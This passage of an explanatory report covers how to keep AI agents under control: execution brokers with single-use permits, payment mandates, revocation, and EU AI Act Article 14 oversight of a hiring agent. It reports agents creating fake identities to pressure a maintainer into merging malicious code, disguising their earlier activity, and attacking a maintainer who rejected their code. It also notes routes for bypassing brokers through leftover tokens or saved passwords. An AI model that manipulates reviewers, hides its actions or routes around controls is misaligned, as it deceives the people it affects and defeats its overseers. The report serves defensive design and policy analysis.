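3. A manager approves this exact refund. The approval software then signs a permit stating the order, amount and card, with an expiry time and a serial number that works only once.
4. The broker compares the permit with the request and checks that nothing relevant has changed since the approval.
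5. The broker creates a credential for this refund alone and uses it to send the money.
6. The broker records the permit, the request and the payment provider's response in a log that the agent can't edit.

If someone hijacks the agent after step 3 and changes the amount to €40,000, the permit no longer matches. A second attempt at the same refund fails because the serial number has already been used. If a colleague has meanwhile refunded half the order, the broker stops at step 4.

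The agent never holds the payment credential or the key that signs permits, and it can't change the rules or the log. But it can still propose a bad refund, and the manager can approve it.

No single prototype includes all of this. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) covers the last three steps, but automated validators issue its permits and people are involved only in emergencies. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) includes the pause for a person. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) deals with how the limits in step 2 should change over time.

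### No way around the check

These designs rest on an old security principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. Every route to an effect must pass through a check that the party being checked cannot alter. If the shop's payment provider also accepts refunds through a website, and the agent's browser has the password saved, the agent can issue refunds there without going through the broker. If the agent can edit the file that contains the €200 limit, it can raise the limit itself.

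In He and Yu's design, the target systems block attempts to bypass the broker. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, an organisation-wide rule rejects high-risk changes unless they come from the broker. On Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, the agent's account can read and propose but can't create, change or delete anything protected.

Some platforms can't enforce a limit as narrow as the permit. AWS, for instance, can restrict a credential to one firewall but not always to one port on it. In such cases, the broker sends the request through its own proxy, which checks the remaining details. If the proxy can't enforce the limit either, the broker refuses the request. The shop would face the same problem if its payment provider only issued tokens that permit any refund. The broker would have to keep the token from the agent and check the amount of each refund itself.

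### What the prototypes showed

The delays are short compared with the time a person needs to read a request:

| Prototype | Typical added delay | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| He and Yu, on Kubernetes | 28.2 milliseconds | Deciding whether to issue the permit |
| He and Yu, on AWS | 136.9 milliseconds | Deciding whether to issue the permit |
| Fatmi | 2.24 milliseconds | Network delays, the action itself and the person's decision |
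| Shajari | Under 0.004 milliseconds | Everything outside one program |

Most of He and Yu's delay came from looking up the target's current state and creating the credential. Checking the permit's signature and contents took less than a third of a millisecond. (Their text gives 105.2 milliseconds for creating an AWS credential and their tables give 46.7, but only the lower figure fits the total.)

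He and Yu also ran 1,000 cases of each of nine attacks and faults, such as permits that had already been used and requests that exceeded their permit. None of the 9,000 cases produced an unauthorised change. However, the cases tested only the checks inside the broker and its proxy. They did not include an agent that bypasses those checks with a token of its own, as PocketOS's agent in effect did, and He and Yu's security proof excludes that case by assumption.

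The broker checks for revocations every five seconds, so after a revocation it took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, to start refusing every affected request. An agent taking 20 actions a minute could complete one or two more in that time. If the broker loses contact with the revocation service, it refuses all requests once its last update is five seconds old.

Fatmi's software converts each request to a standard form and computes a short code, or hash, from the result. Three versions of one email request, one with reordered fields, one with a trailing space and one with an empty extra field, produced the same hash. This makes it harder for an agent to get around a refusal by rewording its request, but someone has to decide which differences don't matter, because a trailing space that is harmless in an email can make a file name refer to a different file.

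The tools in Fatmi's tests acted only if they received a permit for that exact hash. The tests included 30,000 attempts to call a tool directly, reach it through different software or reuse an old permit, and none succeeded. A million duplicate requests caused no double executions. But Fatmi had built these tools to require a permit, while a real payment provider may accept any valid token.

One of Fatmi's figures is hard to reconcile with the rest. Fatmi defines "coverage" as the share of attempts that either ran with a valid permit or did not run, and reports 99.93% for normal operation. By that definition, about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to malformed requests and faults introduced by the test program, so the count may include attempts that failed.

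Shajari starts from the premise that a company usually trusts an agent because of some evidence, such as a test of a particular model under ordinary conditions. If the model or the conditions change, the evidence is still genuine but may no longer apply, and the agent's limits should shrink. In a simulation, a trading agent could place orders of up to $10,000. When the market entered a state in which nobody had evaluated the agent, the software cut the limit to $1,000, ended live trading and required human approval. It restored the old limits when the market returned to normal. The software could never exceed the $30,000 ceiling set by the agent's owner.

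Each change of limits also invalidated earlier authorisations, so an order authorised under the old limits failed before it reached the simulated stockbroker. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme did not affect authorisations or orders.

A product recall could bring the furniture shop hundreds of refund requests unlike any it had tested the agent on. The limit on automatic refunds might then drop from €200 to €50 until staff had reviewed a sample. People would still choose how cautious to be. Given the same evidence, one of Shajari's policies stopped live trading, while another allowed orders up to $5,000. The tests show that the software follows such policies, but not that the policies prevent losses. The method also works only if something detects that conditions have changed.

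### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies are developing a related design for agents that shop. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. It is based on mandates, signed digital documents that record what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the amount and the means of payment, and goes to the companies that handle the money.

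AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two ways to use mandates. If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs a statement of its contents and price. The user reviews and approves the purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software must not involve a language model. If the user will be away, she approves an "open" mandate in advance, such as permission to buy two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. When the agent finds tickets, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase with its own key. The merchant checks the goods against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment. Both must use ordinary code for these checks, even if they use language models elsewhere.

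Approval therefore happens outside the agent, as with an execution broker, but no single service carries out the action. The agent receives a payment token and passes it to the merchant. This is safer than giving the agent a card number because the token should work only for that purchase.

Some of the separation is weaker than it looks. An agent must not use one open mandate to approve several purchases, but the specification makes the shopping agent responsible for following this rule, while elsewhere calling it "a potential attacker". A credential provider that remembers which mandates it has honoured could enforce the rule from outside the agent. One company may also fill several or all of the roles, so the agent's maker could also supply the trusted surface and the payment credential. In one version, the agent's provider signs the mandate with its own key after the user consents, and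 the user has to trust the provider to do this honestly.

The specification recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. Its sample mandate, for a pair of trainers, lasts one hour. But an agent told to buy shoes when the price falls below $100 may need a mandate that lasts for weeks, which gives the user much longer to change her mind and an attacker much longer to misuse the mandate.

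AP2 is further along than the research prototypes, but it can't yet be called deployed. PPC Land dates version 0.2, which added purchases in the user's absence, to 28 April 2026. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes Verifiable Intent, a companion standard from Mastercard. AP2 defines how a user's permission is created and shared, and Verifiable Intent lets merchants, card networks and banks verify it. On 28 July, Lumar, a company that tracks such standards, described AP2 as being in "early pilots" and listed no verified production use by a third party.

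McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported in September on efforts to make competing agentic payment protocols work together. In October, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), EMVCo, the card industry's technical body, was developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer had authorised. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicted that no single protocol would win.

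### The argument for separation

The case for keeping controls outside the agent can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents sometimes attempt actions that their principals have not authorised, through error or because someone has manipulated them.
2. If an agent can alter a control, go around it or satisfy it by itself, the same error or manipulation can defeat the control.
3. Some actions do so much harm that their principals need a control that works even when the agent fails.
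4. Therefore, for those actions, the control must be somewhere the agent can't alter it, go around it or satisfy it by itself.

The incidents in earlier sections support the first premise. The third limits the conclusion to harmful actions, so an agent that renames files in a disposable folder needs no broker. A defender of harnesses would question the second premise, because a harness is ordinary code and a confused model can't necessarily change it. That is correct, but it affects the meaning of "outside" more than the argument. A harness already meets the conclusion's requirement if it runs under a separate account, doesn't share the token with the agent and is out of reach of the agent's commands. Even a remote service fails to meet it if the agent has the administrator's password.

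The argument for keeping things outside the agent is strongest for credentials, because an agent with a powerful token can ignore the other two controls. Little judgement is lost by moving the token to a broker, since a broker can send a refund as well as an agent can.

The argument is nearly as strong for revocation, although a cooperative model can find a safer place to stop. A broker makes it simpler to cut off access because it can stop issuing credentials, so nobody has to track down tokens. But He and Yu use one revocation counter for the whole system, so raising it to stop one agent also cancels every other agent's unused permits. Shajari keeps a separate counter for each agent and principal, which would let the furniture shop stop its refund agent without affecting the one that orders stock.

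The case for moving approval outside the agent is the most mixed, because approval combines a judgement with its enforcement. Enforcement belongs outside, since an agent that can approve its own actions has no approval gate. The judgement is harder to move, because a broker that receives only an order number and an amount doesn't have the user's request, which Claude Code's classifier does. For routine, reversible actions, a check in the harness may be better informed and good enough. For a large refund, the shop can use both, so that the harness screens proposals and the broker blocks payment without a manager's permit.

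### One leftover credential

The proof by He and Yu requires that neither the agent nor the software around it hold standing credentials that can change the live system. They accept that one such token forgotten in a file would defeat the design.

Their best defence is to have the target reject everyone except the broker. A company then doesn't have to find every old token, because those tokens no longer work for dangerous changes. This is possible only if the target supports such a restriction. Railway's account tokens permitted anything their owner could do, so a broker in front of Railway would not have made the token in PocketOS's file any less dangerous. A database that accepts a password from any machine has the same weakness.

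The design by He and Yu lets human operators override the broker when it fails, using separate emergency credentials and leaving a permanent record. If an operator runs a coding agent on the laptop that stores those credentials, the agent may be able to reach them and bypass the broker.

An incomplete broker is still useful because the agent can't misuse tokens it can't reach. But a company that wrongly believes the broker covers everything may relax its other precautions. It could check the broker's coverage by logging in as the agent and trying the forbidden changes directly. He and Yu's nine tests don't include this check.

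### Delay, cost and outages

A delay of a tenth of a second doesn't matter for a refund, but He and Yu advise against using their broker for systems that must react within microseconds. They recommend it for risky, infrequent changes. The number of requests can be a problem even when the delay is acceptable. Their broker handled at most 240 AWS requests a second before Amazon began rejecting its requests for credentials.

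The person in step 3 adds far more delay than the software. While a refund waits for the manager to return from lunch, the order may change, and the broker will then reject the permit. In a simulated workload, He and Yu's broker rejected 4.2% of requests under its strictest setting, which counted even an edited description as a change. If a person had approved those requests, they would have to approve them again, adding to the repetition that wears reviewers down. A shop can reduce these rejections by checking only the facts that matter to a refund, such as the amount already repaid, but it has to choose those facts well.

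If every action must pass through a broker, every agent stops when the broker fails. He and Yu ran three copies of the broker and a database to reduce that risk, and they describe converting an existing system as complex. A company the size of PocketOS is unlikely to build its own broker. The cost is easier to justify if a hosting company or payment provider builds one broker for all its customers.

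### Whoever runs the broker

Moving credentials from many agents to one broker makes the broker an attractive target. He and Yu's guarantees assume that the broker, the permit-signing key and the revocation service are secure. An attacker who controlled the broker could do anything its credentials allow.

The broker's legitimate operator also gains power, because it can see every action that customers' agents attempt and could delay or refuse the ones that help a competitor. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the most valuable position in business payments as shifting toward those who determine what payment software may do. A furniture shop that depends on one such company may lose some control over its business even if it can control its agent better.

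Dividing the roles helps with both problems. The shop could write the rules, its manager could sign approvals with a key on her own phone, and the broker could verify her signature without being able to forge it. An open standard would let the shop change brokers, which is one reason for giving AP2 to an industry body. Even with these measures, the broker can still refuse a request, and a shop with only one payment provider has no alternative.

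### The person at the gate

Keeping approval outside the agent ensures that the agent can't bypass a person's decision, but it doesn't improve the decision, and the person may still be inattentive. The testers who approved most of the planted dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would probably have approved them in a broker's window too.

An incident in July 2026 shows why a separate reviewer is useful and how an agent can put pressure on one. The UK AI Security Institute was testing how well agents could attack a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were turned off. An agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It needed approval from one of the project's maintainers, so it created fake identities and used them to press for approval. The maintainer refused. A member of the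 public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

Approval was outside the agent, and that control held. But because the agent couldn't approve the change itself, it tried to influence the person who could. The institute concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". One alert maintainer is too little evidence to judge how often others would be as careful.

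An agent can keep pressuring a person who has refused its request. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib recounts that an agent published an article attacking his character after he rejected its code. A company's own approvers are less exposed than volunteers, but an agent can put milder pressure on them by repeatedly resubmitting a refund with increasingly urgent explanations. A broker could limit this by blocking repeated proposals for the same order.

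### What an approver should learn from other sources

Even an attentive approver can judge only what she sees. A permit for one exact action specifies the technical request but may reveal nothing about its meaning. He and Yu state that their broker will execute a harmful action if the system issuing permits has approved it, and Fatmi treats whether an action is a good idea as out of scope.

The agent's explanation may contain the same mistake as its request, and in the July incident it was misleading. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes its reply to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair." The accounts supporting the change were also the agent's, so anyone who relied on the conversation would have seen what looked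 like several independent supporters.

The manager deciding on the sofa refund should therefore get the important facts from somewhere else:

| What she needs to know | Where it should come from |
|---|---|
| What the customer paid and what the shop has already refunded | The payment provider |
| Whether the money is going to the original card | The payment provider |
| What the customer asked for | Her original message |
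| Whether the sofa was damaged or has come back | Photographs, the courier or the warehouse |
| Whether the shop could recover a mistaken refund | The payment provider's terms |

The broker, or another service outside the agent, should fetch these facts, because an agent that chooses which records to display can leave out the one that matters. Software can check some of the facts without her. If the sofa cost €400 and the agent added a zero, the rule against refunding more than the customer paid will catch the error. She can then concentrate on questions no rule settles, such as whether the damage looks real. She can still use the agent's explanation as a claim to compare with the evidence.

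The list has to be short and describe consequences in words she understands. For the PocketOS deletion, Railway's systems could have supplied a more useful description than a volume ID, such as "This is the live database, and deleting it also removes the backups you can restore."

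## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: oversight as a legal duty

European law will soon give companies less choice about human oversight for some uses of AI. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, bans a few uses, places few requirements on most systems, and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to make sure that people can oversee them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to appoint people who are fit to oversee them.

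### What the overseer must be able to do

Suppose a logistics company has 20 warehouse jobs and 2,000 applicants. It has bought an agent that reads the applications, scores them, invites 100 people to an interview and emails a rejection to the other 1,900.

Article 14, as it stood on 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 14*), requires the provider to design the agent so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The measures must be proportionate to the agent's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider may build them into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For instance, the provider of a hiring agent could build in a delay before rejections go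 out and instruct employers to check some of them in the meantime.

The article then lists what the overseer, here a recruiter, must be able to do:

| Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | She knows that the provider tested the agent mainly on office jobs, and can see if it is rejecting nearly everyone with a gap in their CV |
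| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a low score may make a good application look worse to her |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 62 is a rank or a probability, and what lowered it |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can invite someone the agent rejected |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She can halt the agent so that no more rejections go out and open applications stay open |

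The provider must make all this possible "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room to argue about how much a given system needs.

Point (b) is the weakest of the five because teaching people about automation bias only partly prevented errors in the experiments described earlier. A provider might satisfy it with a page of training material that leaves recruiters no better at catching mistakes.

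A button that only closes the program would probably not meet point (e)'s requirement of a safe state, because it could leave 600 rejections waiting in a mail server's queue. But the article does not specify whether the stop must work from outside the agent, and it does not mention credentials. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, treat credentials mostly as a matter for Article 15, which covers cybersecurity. They argue that any technical standard for agents with tools would have to settle where in the system to enforce an agent's privileges, and they favour enforcement outside the language model.

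### Two people for a biometric match

The last paragraph of Article 14 sets a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a stadium's cameras to a list of banned fans. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This is the only approval gate in the article. Everywhere else, the overseer must be able to step in, but the system may act if she doesn't. The word "separately" matters because adding a second student to the crew in Skitka's flight experiment did not reduce errors. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

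### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires the logistics company to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A junior recruiter who needs her manager's permission to reverse an applicant's rejection lacks the authority. A recruiter with ten minutes a day for the job arguably lacks the support, though the article sets no minimum time or maximum workload.

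The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists other duties that bear on control. The company must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the agent and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using the agent on them. Applicants who know this can complain, and their complaints may reveal errors that the recruiter missed.

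### Which agents, and from when

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the view that the existing definition of an AI system is enough to cover them, while describing the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". An agent therefore falls under Article 14 only if it is high-risk, and it can become high-risk in two ways:

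| Route into the high-risk class | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| A use listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit, public benefits and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| A safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, if the product needs an outside safety assessment | 2 August 2028 |

The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), the EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. Systems on the market before a cut-off date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

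Most of the agents in earlier sections would probably fall outside Article 14. Nannini and colleagues classify coding agents and customer service agents as mainly subject to the Act's transparency rules, unless they take part in something like a credit decision. Article 14 would therefore not have protected PocketOS's database or Summer Yue's inbox. It aims to protect people whose lives a system's decisions affect, rather than the agent's owner.

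### A person in the process does not change the class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an employer can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a recruiter click "confirm" on every rejection. A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends, and adding a human reviewer doesn't change that purpose. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if promising oversight were enough to exempt them.

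Exemptions cover systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. Human involvement can help a provider show that one of these exemptions applies. No exemption is available to a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. A hiring agent that scores applicants almost certainly profiles them.

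In the draft's examples, tools that schedule interviews or acknowledge applications by email are exempt. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. In another example, software labels some applicants "high risk" after a background check, and recruiters may exclude those people before anyone reads their files. The draft classifies this software as high-risk even though human review is "formally part of the process". An agent that works for the applicant, by tailoring her CV or ranking vacancies for her, falls outside the high-risk category.

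A provider can't avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent sorts applications, a second scores them and a third sends the emails, the combination is assessed as a single system under the draft. The draft explicitly applies this principle to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

The most disputed part concerns agents sold for general use. If a provider presents its agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" that could bring chatbots and agentic systems under the high-risk rules. A general office agent might then need Article 14 controls even for a customer who only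 uses it to sort invoices. Providers would have a strong incentive to exclude high-risk uses such as hiring clearly in all their materials. An employer that used an agent for hiring despite such an exclusion could take on the provider's duties.

These guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. The consultation ran until 23 July, and Secure Privacy reports that the Commission had extended it by a month. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the date for adopting the final text. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators are likely to start from them.

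### The technical standard

Article 14 doesn't specify how fast a stop must work or how many decisions one person can oversee. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

Oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. In January 2026, oversight was part of prEN 18229-1, together with logging and transparency. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft issued in May by the two European standards bodies, limits prEN 18229-1 to logging. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by the German standards institute, the oversight draft appeared on 7 August and was open for public comment until 7 October.

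The standard isn't final either. After missing deadlines for the full set of standards in April and August 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted emergency measures to finish by the last quarter of 2026. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the European Parliament listed the rest as still in development.

The table of contents published by DIN suggests that the drafters considered fast systems. It lists clauses on the time available to react, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The measures fall into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. The clauses on biometric identification cover keeping reviewers independent and technically preventing the use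 of unreviewed matches.

Much of the law's practical meaning will therefore depend on a document written by committees, which costs at least €105.20 to read in draft. In late November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in the drafting process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The hiring agent put to the test

The recruiter would need more than 63 hours to check all 1,900 rejections at two minutes each, and Article 14 does not clearly require her to do so. The employer would also have to consider Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means.

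The simplest improvement is to hold every rejection for three days. If the agent sends rejections immediately, the recruiter can still write again to someone it wrongly rejected, but that only helps until the company fills the jobs or the applicant takes work elsewhere. A three-day hold costs the company almost nothing and lets the recruiter override a rejection as most people would expect, by stopping it before it is sent.

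She then has to find the mistakes. Suppose the agent treats time spent caring for a child as a lack of experience, and has wrongly rejected 38 people for this reason. A random sample of 100 rejections takes her three hours and twenty minutes to read. On average it contains two of the 38, and it has about a one in eight chance of containing none. Even if she sees one, she may agree with the agent, since each rejection looks reasonable by itself.

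A report that compares rejection rates for applicants with and without career gaps would help her much more. Software could also list everyone who meets the written requirements but got a low score. These tools address point (a), noticing anomalies, and take minutes to use. The company would have a good case that a person can effectively oversee the agent if she had these tools, the hold, a working stop and the authority to overrule it. A "confirm" button beside each rejection would probably achieve less, although it would look more like human control.

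### Can oversight law keep up with agents?

Critics think Article 14 suits an older kind of software, which recommends a decision and leaves someone time to disregard it. An agent may send an email or delete a file before anyone reviews the action, so there may be nothing left to override. A stop button is useful only if someone notices the problem in time.

Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. In their view, the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. An agent that gains new tools and adapts to its surroundings fits none of these assumptions well. Nannini and colleagues go further and conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet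 the Act's requirements. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could produce agents that evade oversight.

Defenders of the article can reply that it never requires anyone to watch each step. Oversight measures must suit the system's autonomy, and the provider may build them in before the sale. A limit on how many people the agent may reject in an hour would count, much as US trading rules rely on limits set before an order reaches the exchange. The written agenda and periodic inspection that Baum and colleagues propose as "anticipatory oversight" might also count. The draft standard's clause on infeasible real-time intervention also supports this reading.

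This reply is a convincing reading of the text, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the overseer must still be able to override the output "in any particular situation" and to stop the system safely. If an agent acts too fast for that, the natural conclusion is that the provider must slow it down, make its actions reversible or keep it out of high-risk uses. The danger is that providers will instead cite the words "as appropriate and proportionate" to argue that little oversight is appropriate because little is possible.

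How serious this is depends on the use. Nearly all decisions about hiring, admissions, credit and benefits can wait a day, so an employer that lets its agent reject people within seconds is choosing speed it doesn't need. An agent that helps run an electricity grid may have to act before anyone could read an alert, and a blackout can't be undone, so oversight there has to rely almost entirely on limits set beforehand.

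### Green's objection: oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made a more basic objection two years before the Act became law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found two faults. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, for reasons familiar from the experiments on automation bias. The second is that, as a result, a government can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and appear to have dealt with the danger by promising human oversight. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the front-line worker who failed to correct the machine rather than on the agency that chose it.

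Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show good evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The logistics company could produce such evidence fairly cheaply with canaries, the planted errors described earlier. It could have the agent reject 50 applications that experienced recruiters agree are strong, then count how many of those rejections the overseer reverses. If she reverses only ten, her oversight is a weak reason to buy the agent.

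A bad result doesn't prove that the agent makes hiring worse, because the company's recruiters also reject good people when they work without software. But a company that relies on this argument is defending the agent's own accuracy, which it should then demonstrate directly. Green argues that an overseer who catches few errors can't make up for an agent that nobody has shown to be good enough.

It is unclear whether Article 14 already requires this kind of evidence, though the word "effectively" could be read that way. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of how well oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the hiring agent has a stop button, but it would take an experiment to find out whether the recruiter presses it when she should. Regulators will be tempted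 to use checklists because they are cheap and treat every company the same. If regulators settle for checklists, Green's criticism will apply fully to the Act. Even demanding tests would not provide the public approval he wants, though he designed that requirement for governments rather than private employers.

### Guidance written for agents

Two official bodies outside Europe have addressed agents directly. Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI, cited throughout the earlier sections, is voluntary. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It consists mostly of questions for industry and proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents.

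| | Approval | Credentials | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 14 and 26 | Two people must confirm a remote biometric match; otherwise a person must be able to override | Not mentioned | A stop that leaves the system in a safe state; suspension if the deployer finds a risk |
| Singapore | Checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, with short and clear requests | Narrow, time-limited, and no wider than the authority of the person granting them | Ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline |
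| NIST concept paper | Asks how to link an agent's identity to the person who authorises its action | Asks how least privilege can work when nobody can predict what an agent will need | Asks how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys |

The EU text is the only one of the three that will bind companies, but it is the least specific about software. NIST asks the most technical questions without committing anyone to an answer. Singapore's framework is the most useful to a company setting up an agent now. It also advises organisations to check that their human oversight stays effective over time, which is close to what Green wants.

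Article 14 allows the hiring agent to hold a permanent token for the company's entire email system, provided that the recruiter can understand, overrule and stop the agent, although the Act's cybersecurity rules might prohibit this. Under Singapore's advice, the agent would instead get a token that can only send messages from the recruitment address and that expires when the vacancy closes.
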